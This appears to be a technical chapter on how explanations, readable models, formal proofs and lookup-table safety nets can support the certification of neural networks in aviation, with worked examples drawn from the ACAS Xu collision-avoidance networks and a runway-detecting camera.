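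Proven performance can still mislead, because a team proves or measures it against a specification and a test set, and both may contain the same mistake as the training data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, describes an image classifier, of an older type than neural networks, that recognised horses well on a standard test. Heat maps showed that it was often responding to a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Because the test pictures came from the same collection, the tag raised the test score too. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

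Similarly, if heat maps suggest that the camera depends on the runway lights, the team can add a requirement that it must also work with the lights off, then collect such images and test it. Engineers can only collect data for conditions they think of, and an odd heat map sometimes draws attention to one they had missed. In this case, someone might have thought of the condition without a heat map, and more varied data would also have exposed the fault.

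This is a good reason to use explanations in development, but it does not show that safety is impossible without them. The heat map suggests a fault, while the evidence for safety comes from the new requirement and the test. Explanations easily miss cues that nobody is looking for, so a set of unsuspicious maps is weak evidence that no fault exists and cannot by itself show the absence of unintended behaviour that EXP-02 mentions. Explanations are also needed less for collision avoidance, where a table lists the required answers, than for the camera, whose specification consists largely of labelled images.

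## Models that can be read, and explanations that support a proof

Heat maps come from a separate method, so someone has to check whether they match the network's calculation. Engineers can avoid this problem by building a model whose calculation is the explanation, or they can keep the network and prove a narrower claim about it.

### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for readable models is by Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It has three premises:

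1. People who make high-stakes decisions need explanations that match what the model calculates.
2. A separate explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere.
3. Models that people can read are often just as accurate.

The first premise rests partly on the need to combine a model's output with outside facts. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The score ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this may give the charge the wrong weight. A crew that hears of slush on the runway has to know whether the predicted braking distance already accounts for it. A list of the model's inputs would be enough in both cases, so these examples support a weaker requirement than the premise states.

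Rudin points out that if an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases. An explanation can also agree with the model's outputs but rely on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race had weight in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS may use only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

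This argument is convincing against explanations that imitate a whole model, but it doesn't rule out more limited ones. For example, the explanation "the answer cannot change while these pixels stay the same" can be exactly true without reproducing the network.

For the third premise, Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs over 130 factors. If clerks mistyped 1% of the factors, 73% of COMPAS forms would contain a mistake. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, as Rudin notes, so matching its accuracy is weak evidence about neural networks. Her work on predicting failures in New York's power grid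 is more relevant. There, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data.

### Sums of curves

An additive model calculates its score as

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each fᵢ depends on one input, so engineers can plot it as a curve. Changing one input changes the score by the difference between two points on its curve, whatever the other inputs are. The braking network has 15 inputs, so 15 plots would show the entire model.

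This structure also makes proofs easy. If each input may vary within its own range, the lowest possible score is exactly b plus the sum of each curve's lowest value over that range. To find out whether worse brakes ever shorten the predicted distance, an engineer would only need to check whether any of the brake curves falls. A solver took hours to answer the same question for the ordinary network.

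Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) gave the standard example of what such plots can reveal. Their additive model of deaths from pneumonia showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Doctors could see the pattern in the model and remove it.

The main weakness of additive models is that they miss interactions. In an invented example, an aircraft needs 300 metres to stop on a dry runway at one speed and 600 metres at a higher speed, and a wet runway doubles both distances.

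| | Lower speed | Higher speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 300 m | 600 m |
| Wet | 600 m | 1,200 m |

An additive model must add the same distance for the higher speed on both surfaces, but in this table the higher speed adds 300 metres on one and 600 on the other. The best additive model is therefore wrong by 75 metres in every cell. An additive model that predicts the logarithm of the distance can fit the table exactly, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Designers can also add a few terms that each depend on two inputs, and people can still plot these terms.

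Correlated inputs can make an additive model's curves misleading. If two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data, the curves x₁ and 0 give the same predictions as 2x₁ and −x₂, but in the second pair x₂ appears to lower the score. Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues found in 2021 that equally accurate additive models can have different and even contradictory curves. The curves accurately describe how the model uses its inputs, but may not show how those inputs relate to the real outcome.

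### Named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-named concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions, which guarantees that the image affects the answer only through them. To decide whether a runway is in view, the model could score "runway edges", "threshold markings" and "approach lights", then combine the three scores with a short formula. In the version Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a person can also correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. The runway's corner positions would need a different method, since no list of yes-or-no concepts determines them to within two pixels.

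A score may not measure the concept it is named after. Suppose "runway edges" scores 0.91 over farmland and 0.93 over a city. A person reads both as "edges visible", but the final formula can use the difference to tell the landscapes apart, which is called leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with a model that had to separate odd from even digits using two concepts, whether the digit was a four and whether it was a five. They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false, yet the model did clearly better than guessing.

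Rounding every score to 0 or 1 closes most of this channel for a short list of concepts, but usually reduces accuracy. Long lists remain suspect because An Yan and colleagues (2023) found that large sets of concepts written by a language model worked about as well for classifying images as equally large sets of random words. A good result from hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the model uses their meanings.

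### B-cos networks

B-cos networks, by Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele (2022), change the basic unit so that an ordinary-looking image network supplies its own heat map. Each unit has weights w of length 1 and calculates

output = |cos θ|^(B−1) · (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here θ is the angle between the weights and the input. With B = 1, the output is a plain weighted sum. With B = 2, a common choice, the output shrinks when the input points in a different direction from the weights. For a given image, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the product of these matrices is a matrix W(x). The network's output is exactly W(x)·x, so the contributions of the pixels add up to the score.

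Ordinary networks can have this property too. The two-input example from the discussion of proofs, max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂), equals 0·x₁ + 2·x₂ near the point (1, 0.5). In large ReLU networks, such maps look like noise. In B-cos networks, they tend to show recognisable parts of objects, because a unit reaches a high output only if its weights line up with the input, and training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images. B-cos networks also take each colour value v together with 1 − v as input, so that a black tyre mark can contribute to the output.

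An exact sum can still mislead. Take one unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4).

1. The weighted sum is 3, and the input has length 5, so cos θ is 3/5 = 0.6.
2. The output is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the map credits all of it to the first input.
3. If the second input drops to zero, cos θ becomes 1 and the output rises to 3.

The map assigned no credit to the second input, yet removing that input changed the output by two thirds. The map correctly divides the score for this x, but W(x) changes with x, so the map does not predict the output for a different x.

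A structure can describe a model faithfully without people being able to understand it. A network's millions of weights, for example, describe it perfectly. An additive model with 300 curves is as faithful as one with 15, but few people would study all 300, and Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can hold in mind at once. The experiment with apartment prices showed that even a short formula can overwhelm readers.

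### The cost in accuracy

The table compares each design with an ordinary network on the same task. The additive model results are from Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021), who built each curve from a small neural network. The concept bottleneck results are from Koh and colleagues, except the ImageNet result, which is from Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who let a language model propose the concepts. The B-cos result is from a later paper by its inventors and colleagues (2024). AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived.

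| Design | Task | Readable design | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Deaths in intensive care, AUC | 0.830 | 0.832 |
| Additive | House prices in California, typical error | $56,000 | $49,000 |
| Concept bottleneck | Severity of knee arthritis, typical error in grades | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Concept bottleneck | 200 species of bird, accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | ImageNet, accuracy | 72.0% | 76.1% |
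| B-cos | ImageNet, accuracy | 75.9% | 76.1% |

Rudin's third premise holds up well for tables of meaningful measurements. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 such data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The house prices are an exception, but one consistent with the theory, because location depends on latitude and longitude together.

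For images, Rudin makes the weaker claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The B-cos result supports this, but B-cos is also the least informative design, because it gives a separate heat map for each image and no overview of the model. Concept bottlenecks are more informative but usually lose more accuracy.

Rudin also suggests that companies selling a black box for high-stakes use should have to report how accurate a readable model would be. An authority could reasonably ask for this for the braking network. For the runway camera, any fully readable model would probably be far less accurate than the network.

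### Inputs that fix the answer

If the network has to stay unreadable, the team can still prove limited statements about why it gave an answer. An abductive explanation, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang contrast with heuristic attribution methods, is a set of inputs that fixes the output whatever the others do within a stated range. In symbols, a set A explains the answer for x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every allowed x′ that agrees with x on A

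Suppose the camera's three concepts, each between 0 and 1, feed the score

s = 2·edges + markings + lights − 1.5

and the answer is "runway" when s is positive. In a clear image all three are 1, so s is 2.5. The lowest possible score shows which sets are sufficient.

| Held at 1 | Lowest score when the rest vary from 0 to 1 | Explains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 0.5 | Yes |
| Markings and lights | 0.5 | Yes |
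| Markings only | −0.5 | No |
| Lights only | −0.5 | No |

"Edges" and "markings and lights" are both minimal explanations, because removing any member from either set would leave the answer undetermined. Only "edges" is a minimum explanation, one with the fewest members. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same pattern. A certified explanation may therefore be one of several, and a person who sees only "markings and lights" could wrongly conclude that the edges don't matter.

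The usual algorithm frees one input at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the answer can now change. If it can't, the input stays free; otherwise the algorithm keeps it as part of the explanation. If the algorithm starts with the edges, it frees them and must then keep the markings and lights. If it starts with the markings, it frees the markings and lights and keeps the edges. It cannot test the inputs separately and free all that pass, because each of the three passes on its own, but the answer can change if all three vary together.

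### Size and cost on real networks

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this algorithm to image networks, releasing the least sensitive pixels first. When each of a handwritten digit's 784 pixels could vary by 5% of the full range, the average explanation contained 181 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. For traffic signs, where pixels could vary by only 0.5%, it contained 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. Anchors, a faster method that provides no proof, gave larger explanations, and only 37 of 100 remained valid when the researchers replaced the supposedly irrelevant parts of each digit with parts of 1,000 other images.

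They also tried a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The explanations included the line and also an empty stretch of taxiway, because a line appearing there would change the estimate. A heat map that matched a pilot's intuition would probably omit that stretch.

The method needs one verifier query per pixel. The runway camera has 262,144 pixels, so even at the speed achieved for digits, one explanation would take 16 hours, and queries about a larger network take longer. Later work has attacked both size and time:

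- Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cut the size by 38% for traffic signs and the time by 90% for digits. They also found that the size of an explanation can help to detect wrong answers and unfamiliar images.
- *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified network and refines it only where necessary, which saved 36% to 56% of the time on three image collections.
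- Boumazouza and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus, free many pixels at once. They use linear bounds to limit how much each pixel can lower the score. In the example, edges can take away 2 and the others 1 each, from a score of 2.5, so markings and lights can go together but edges and markings can't. This gave them the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep network, on CIFAR-10 photographs.

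Explanations for bigger networks are less useful as well as slower to compute. When the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, a cautious algorithm has to keep that pixel in the explanation. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) shows an example from a digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs, where these undecided pixels make the explanation cover much of the image. The paper's alternative separates pixels where the verifier found a change in the network's answer from those where it reached no result. In the same image, the first group is small and points to a plausible change from one digit to another.

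Like a proof of local robustness, the certificate does not extend to fog or a shift of the camera. It also does not show whether the network should depend on the pixels in the explanation. If the explanation consists of the approach lights, the certificate proves that the lights are enough for this answer, but the network's dependence on them might be the fault the team is looking for.

### Gradients of robust networks

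Robustness makes formal explanations shorter. If the three concepts could vary by only 0.3, the score would never fall below 1.3, so no input would have to stay fixed and the explanation would be empty. With VeriX, every pixel of one handwritten zero also became irrelevant once the permitted change was reduced to 1%. An engineer therefore has to choose a range large enough to give an informative explanation but small enough for the verifier to handle.

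Robustness can also improve ordinary gradient maps. Suppose a two-class score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and equals 0.7 for some image. Then no image closer than 0.7 can get the other answer. If the score falls at the full rate of 1 as the image moves against the gradient, a step of length 0.7 reaches the decision boundary, so the gradient shows the smallest change that would reach it. In an ordinary network, the slope can change after a tiny step, so the gradient may describe little beyond that step.

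Mathieu Serrurier and colleagues (2023) trained Lipschitz networks with a loss that encourages this steady slope. The networks' gradient maps were less noisy than those of ordinary networks, and on ImageNet the maps agreed unusually well with the regions that people had marked as important. Agreement with people shows only that the maps are plausible. The argument about distance is better evidence that they are faithful, though trained networks satisfy its condition only approximately.

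Harshay Shah and colleagues (2021) tested faithfulness more directly, using images in which one block contained a digit and another contained an uninformative pattern. Gradients of ordinary networks often highlighted the uninformative block, while those of adversarially trained networks mostly did not. Neither result guarantees that a gradient map will be stable.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

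The certificates so far each cover a single image. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a network's accuracy over all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. If researchers understand the algorithm, they should need fewer calculations to prove how often the network is right.

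They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, each with a single attention layer. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs.

The network's weights show that it attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. If the input is 22, 22, 22 and 23, the 23 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 22s combined. Different proofs use different amounts of this understanding.

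| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle proof saves work by combining cases. Suppose an input's largest number is m, its last number is q, and its other two numbers are a and b. The researchers proved that the network is right on this input if it is right on every input made up of m, q and a, and on every input made up of m, q and b. They therefore have to consider about 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴, and they save much more work by storing intermediate results.

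The shortest proof in the table also relies on attention rising steeply with size. When q, a and b are all well below m, it checks only the worst case for a and b instead of every value. Some variants also replace a table of attention scores with its dominant pattern, which is about 620 times stronger than the next one. One of these variants proves an accuracy of 67.5%. The remainder of the attention table is small, but nobody has a simple description of it, so such a proof must always assume its worst possible effect. These assumed effects compound when several such remainders pass through the network, which Gross and colleagues regard as the main obstacle to scaling. In one variant, approximating three matrices separately made the assumed error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless.

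They also found that proof variants relying on the dominant pattern gave tighter bounds for networks where that pattern was stronger, even when the proofs were equally long. This suggests that a bound can measure how well an explanation fits the network. Heat maps offer no such measure. But the measure is imperfect. A proof with as many operations as the shortest one, but without one algebraic trick, guarantees an accuracy of only 35% instead of 70%. Both proofs reflect the same understanding of the network, so a loose bound may only mean that nobody has yet found a better proof.

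The saving has no practical value for this task, since a graphics processor can run all 16.8 million inputs in well under a minute. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) put the method to better use in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, where they settled a disagreement between two earlier teams over how small networks learn to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. Neither team's explanation led to a useful bound. Their new explanation, which drew on both, gave a proof that was three times faster than running every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects.

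### How far such proofs scale

People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activity in many layers with one list of features. The proof bounds the description's error layer by layer:

new error ≤ K · previous error + error added by this layer

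K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If every layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10 when K is 2 but only 0.1 when K is 1, so the architectures that make robustness easy to certify should help here too. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method produced informative bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model.

A proof of accuracy also needs a right answer for every input. Such answers exist for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but not for runway images. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) avoid the need for right answers by comparing the network with a circuit, a subset of its components thought to produce some behaviour. They give the circuit and the full network the same input, use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs, and remove components from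 the circuit as long as the bound holds. For small image networks, this yields circuits that provably match the network throughout a region around chosen images. Circuits chosen by testing samples could stop matching after extremely small changes to the input.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied similar checks to language models. Researchers often interpret these models by training a simpler stand-in for a layer and reading its active features. Replacing one word with a synonym changed many of the most active features. Retraining a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, cut the certified gap between it and the layer by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. The model itself is probably part of the cause, since it changed its next-word prediction for 21% of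 the one-word replacements, and a faithful explanation of an unstable network has to be unstable too. The certificates cover only one layer at a time because verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through the whole model.

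## A network combined with a lookup table: collision avoidance

Understanding a network matters less when the right answer for every input is already recorded. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to this. Engineers have a table of advisories and want a network only because the table is too large for an aircraft's computer. A network combined with stored corrections for its mistakes is called a safety net.

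### A table too large to fly

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. ACAS X is its intended successor. The Xa version gives vertical advisories to airliners, and the Xu version adds horizontal ones for drones.

The designers of ACAS X described an encounter as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every next state. A computer then calculated the expected cost of each action a in each state s:

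Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, such as the disturbance of an alert. The sum weights each possible next state s′ by its probability P and assumes that the system will then choose the lowest-cost action a′. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 1. If carrying on leads to a collision in 0.05% of cases, its expected cost is 5. If turning lowers this to 0.01%, its expected cost is 2, made up of 1 for the remaining collision risk and 1 for the alert, so the system advises a turn.

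The result is a table with a cost for each advisory at every point on a grid of states. In flight, the system interpolates between neighbouring grid points and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw table needs hundreds of gigabytes. A horizontal table with about 180 times fewer entries still exceeds 2 GB, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB.

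An early design replaced that horizontal table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn and a strong right turn. Lower scores are better.

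### What Reluplex proved

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with an early verifier that splits undecided ReLUs into cases.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 h |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
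| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 11 h |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 h |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Violated | 11 h |
| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | All proved | 83 h |

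The checks that finished took about ten days in total, though verifiers have become much faster since. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory. The violation after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also found this disagreement, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Even complete proofs of all ten properties would have shown much less than agreement with the table. A network that always answered "strong left" would satisfy both properties for an intruder directly ahead. It would violate the property for an intruder on the left, but someone had to think of that property, and it covers only one region for one network. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) also object that the ten properties have no explicit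 link to the collision-avoidance standard.

The properties also concern single advisories, whereas a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and the aircraft's response to each. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that there is no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) searched backwards from unsafe states and found that the early networks did not always keep the aircraft apart. However, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer verified safety over whole encounters for two simpler systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS (usually called VCAS and HCAS). Both are open-source imitations of early ACAS X versions.

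### Building a safety net

The version by Christensen and colleagues works as follows for HCAS and VCAS.

1. Engineers train the networks on every grid point. They hold back no test data because no other inputs exist, and memorising the table is the aim.
2. They run the networks at every grid point and compare each advisory with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store the grid point and the table's advisory.
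4. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks for it among the stored entries.
5. If it finds the point, it issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

Let T(s) be the table's advisory at grid point s and N(s) the network's. If s is in the store, the system issues T(s). If it isn't, the system issues N(s), which the comparison showed to be equal to T(s). The system therefore matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is.

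The argument assumes that the network gives the same answers in flight as it gave during the comparison. Rounding can differ between computers, so engineers should repeat the comparison on the aircraft's own computer. VCAS takes 46 microseconds per answer on a workstation, so comparing all 36.5 million grid points would take about half an hour. On a computer a hundred times slower, it would take about two days.

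### What a poor network costs

A poor network makes the store larger:

memory = networks + share of disagreements × grid points × bytes per entry

The VCAS networks disagree with the table at 2.23% of grid points, so the store holds about 814,000 entries at roughly 280 bytes each, or 221 MiB. With 10% disagreement, it would grow to about 1 GB. If the networks were wrong at every point, the store would contain the whole table and the networks would serve no purpose.

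Christensen and colleagues looked for the most efficient design by varying the number and width of the layers, the activation function and the training target, training each combination five times. Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Training small networks to pick the best advisory, rather than to reproduce every cost, reduced the typical share of stored points at least tenfold.

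| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks | 40, with 3 layers of 100 units | 9, with 5 layers of 100 units |
| Agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory | 20 µs | 46 µs |
| Training time | 77 h | 269 h |

ACAS X updates its advice about once a second, so both systems are easily fast enough. In the preliminary runs, the typical VCAS network had a much lower error rate than the typical HCAS network, yet the final average for VCAS is worse. A few of the nine VCAS networks probably make most of the errors, and improving those would shrink the store considerably.

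The authors compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, but HCAS and VCAS are far smaller systems. Once the system rounds to the nearest grid point, it needs only the best advisory at that point. A plain list of these advisories, with one byte per grid point, would need 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the safety nets meant to compress them, and the HCAS networks alone need more memory than the HCAS list.

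Better packing would change the result for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a simple binary format would shrink its safety net to 20 MiB. With four bytes per entry, enough to identify the grid point and its advisory, the safety net would take about 4.5 MiB, compared with 17 MiB for a list packed into half a byte per grid point. A safety net can therefore save memory on a large table, but neither published version does.

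Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu has 1.2 billion states for each part of the system that HCAS covers with 53,792, mainly because HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. With 40 such parts and the same agreement rate, the store would hold 168 million entries. At five bytes each, they would take up 840 MB, more memory than the flight computer has. The agreement rate could also fall, since the networks would have to learn the effect of two more inputs. Christensen and colleagues therefore present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for certified ACAS X.

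Another drawback of a network that returns only the best advisory is that ACAS X cannot adjust the costs in flight, as it sometimes does, for example near the ground or when the other aircraft is also manoeuvring on advice. A production system might therefore need to reproduce the costs too.

### Between the grid points

Agreement at two neighbouring grid points does not guarantee agreement between them. Take a network with one input x that advises a turn whenever the following score is positive:

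max(0, x − 0.4) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)

At the grid points x = 0 and x = 1, the score is zero. At x = 0.5 it is 0.1, so the network advises a turn that neither check would reveal.

Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding each input to a grid point, so the network never receives an input from between the grid points. Jia and Rinard (2021) had proposed the same step for the ACAS Xu networks in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. This step replaces a slow proof about the network's internal calculation with a finite number of runs, and it avoids the rounding errors that can mislead a verifier. Jia and Rinard add that using the nearest grid point has given acceptable accuracy for ACAS in simulation.

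That may not hold for a grid as coarse as the HCAS grid, where neighbouring directions are 9° apart. Rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 5,000 feet, this shifts its apparent position almost 400 feet sideways. Aircraft count as nearly colliding when they are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Rounding also weakens the claim that the comparison covers EASA's objective on stability, LM-12. Slight sensor noise can move a state across the midpoint between two grid points, and the advisory then jumps if the table gives different advice at those points. The comparison shows that the system reproduces the table's jumps correctly, but not whether they are acceptable. The claim is sound for the generalisation gap, because the gap between the system and the table is zero on rounded inputs.

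Damour and colleagues had earlier checked whole regions of the state space. They divided it into boxes with grid points as corners and required every advisory the network gives inside a box to match the table's advisory at one or more of that box's corners. A fast method based on bounds settled many boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower verifiers took roughly 50 to 60 hours to check the rest. Any box that failed went into the safety net, together with the relevant part of the original table.

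This guarantee covers every state in a box, without rounding, but the researchers obtained it only for a reduced problem. They fixed the aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, which left 304,000 boxes out of about 36.8 billion in the full space. Checking the full space at the same rate would take about 700 years of computing, although many computers could share the work. The researchers chose these speeds because they are the worst case "most of the time", so the result is not a proof for all speeds.

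The two selected network designs agreed with the table at 95.4% and 95.8% of its points. Beyond 10,000 feet, the table's answer is "clear of conflict" in 95% of cases, so even a program that always gave this answer would do about as well there. The networks were less accurate at short distances, where a wrong turn is most dangerous.

Neither version exactly reproduces a table that interpolates. Suppose the intruder is slightly to the left at one grid point and slightly to the right at the next, with these invented costs:

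| Advisory | Intruder slightly left | Halfway (interpolated) | Intruder slightly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Carry on | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The interpolated table advises flying straight at an intruder that is directly ahead, even though the best action at each grid point is a turn. Rounding would pick one of the turns. The box method would accept either turn and reject "carry on". Departing from the interpolated table is an improvement here, but engineers cannot assume that it always will be.

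### When the table is wrong

A safety net reproduces the table's mistakes along with its good advice. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, looked for such mistakes in a version of ACAS Xa without a neural network. They worked out which advisories would prevent a near-collision if both aircraft otherwise flew straight and the pilot complied within a stated delay. They proved these conditions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and then compared the conditions with the table at all 648.6 billion grid points.

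With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table's advisory was potentially unsafe at 2.3% of points where a better one existed. In one case, an aircraft was climbing and would have passed the intruder's altitude safely, but the table's "do not climb" advisory led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers began to correct.

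The 2.3% figure overstates the danger in one respect, since the analysis assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while ACAS X often corrects its advisory later. It is also a share of grid points, not of flights. Even so, agreement with this table would have been poor evidence of safety in the cases that the developers later fixed. Besides checking agreement, Damour and colleagues used simulations to compare the two systems' behaviour over whole encounters. Jeannin and colleagues suggest using their conditions in flight to replace unsafe advisories, a check that would not depend on the table being right.

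### Tasks without a table

The safety net works only if the possible inputs are few enough to list and each has a trusted answer. The braking network might qualify, because a slow physical model can supply the answers. Its four brakes have 5⁴ = 625 combinations of modes. If each of the other five inputs had 20 grid values, the table would have two billion entries. At one second per entry, a thousand processors could fill it in about three weeks. Because stopping distance varies continuously, engineers would have to accept network outputs within, say, five metres of the physical model's answers and store the model's answers for the remaining entries.

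The runway camera has no such list. Even if the team stored a correction for every labelled image the network got wrong, the next approach would produce an image not in the store.

### What the table explains

When the system in flight matches the table, an investigator can find the grid point for a recorded encounter, look up its advisory and compare it with what the aircraft displayed, without knowing how the network reached its answer. If the original costs are still available on the ground, she can also see how close the alternatives were. Unlike a heat map, which can misrepresent a network, the table is accurate at every grid point.

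The stored entries also form a complete record of where the network is wrong. Christensen and colleagues keep them in a readable format for this reason, although this takes more memory. Developers can use the record to see whether errors cluster, for example among intruders directly behind, where the measured direction jumps from 180° to −180°. The researchers suspect that this jump causes many of the HCAS errors and suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead.

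But nobody can understand the system by reading 36.5 million entries. Each entry gives an advisory without the reason for it, which depends on the probabilities and costs that the designers chose. A pilot who sees "descend" therefore cannot learn from the safety net why descending is better than climbing.

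## From known behaviour to adequacy for the operating conditions

The runway camera has no table of right answers, so its team has to argue from samples and partial proofs. The team might have an overall error rate, proofs of stability around some images, and heat maps. This evidence describes how the network behaves but doesn't show that the behaviour is good enough for landing an aircraft.

A learned component is adequate for its operating conditions if it performs as well as the system's safety analysis requires in every region of its ODD, and if the system detects when conditions leave the ODD and handles this safely. Adequacy therefore depends on the use. For example, a network may be adequate for outlining the runway on a screen but not for steering towards it.

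*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), a master's thesis from ETH Zürich, makes a similar division between "inherently safe design" and "run-time error detection". Its example is a network that estimates an aircraft's sideways offset and heading on a runway. The design half aims to keep the network's internal variables for these two quantities separate from those for irrelevant ones, such as the time of day. Engineers can check this by trying to predict the time of day from the variables for offset and heading. The separation has failed if a linear model can make this prediction, but a more complicated dependence may still exist if it can't.

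### A verdict for each region

Suppose the safety analysis finds that the landing software can cope if at most 5% (an invented figure) of the images in any region have a corner more than two pixels off. The team could then proceed as follows.

1. Divide the ODD into regions, for example by visibility, sun height and runway surface.
2. Measure or prove accuracy, stability and robustness in each region.
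3. Compare the results with the requirement, allowing for chance. Six errors in 200 independent images is 3%, but the true rate could be nearly 6% at 95% confidence, so this region has not passed.
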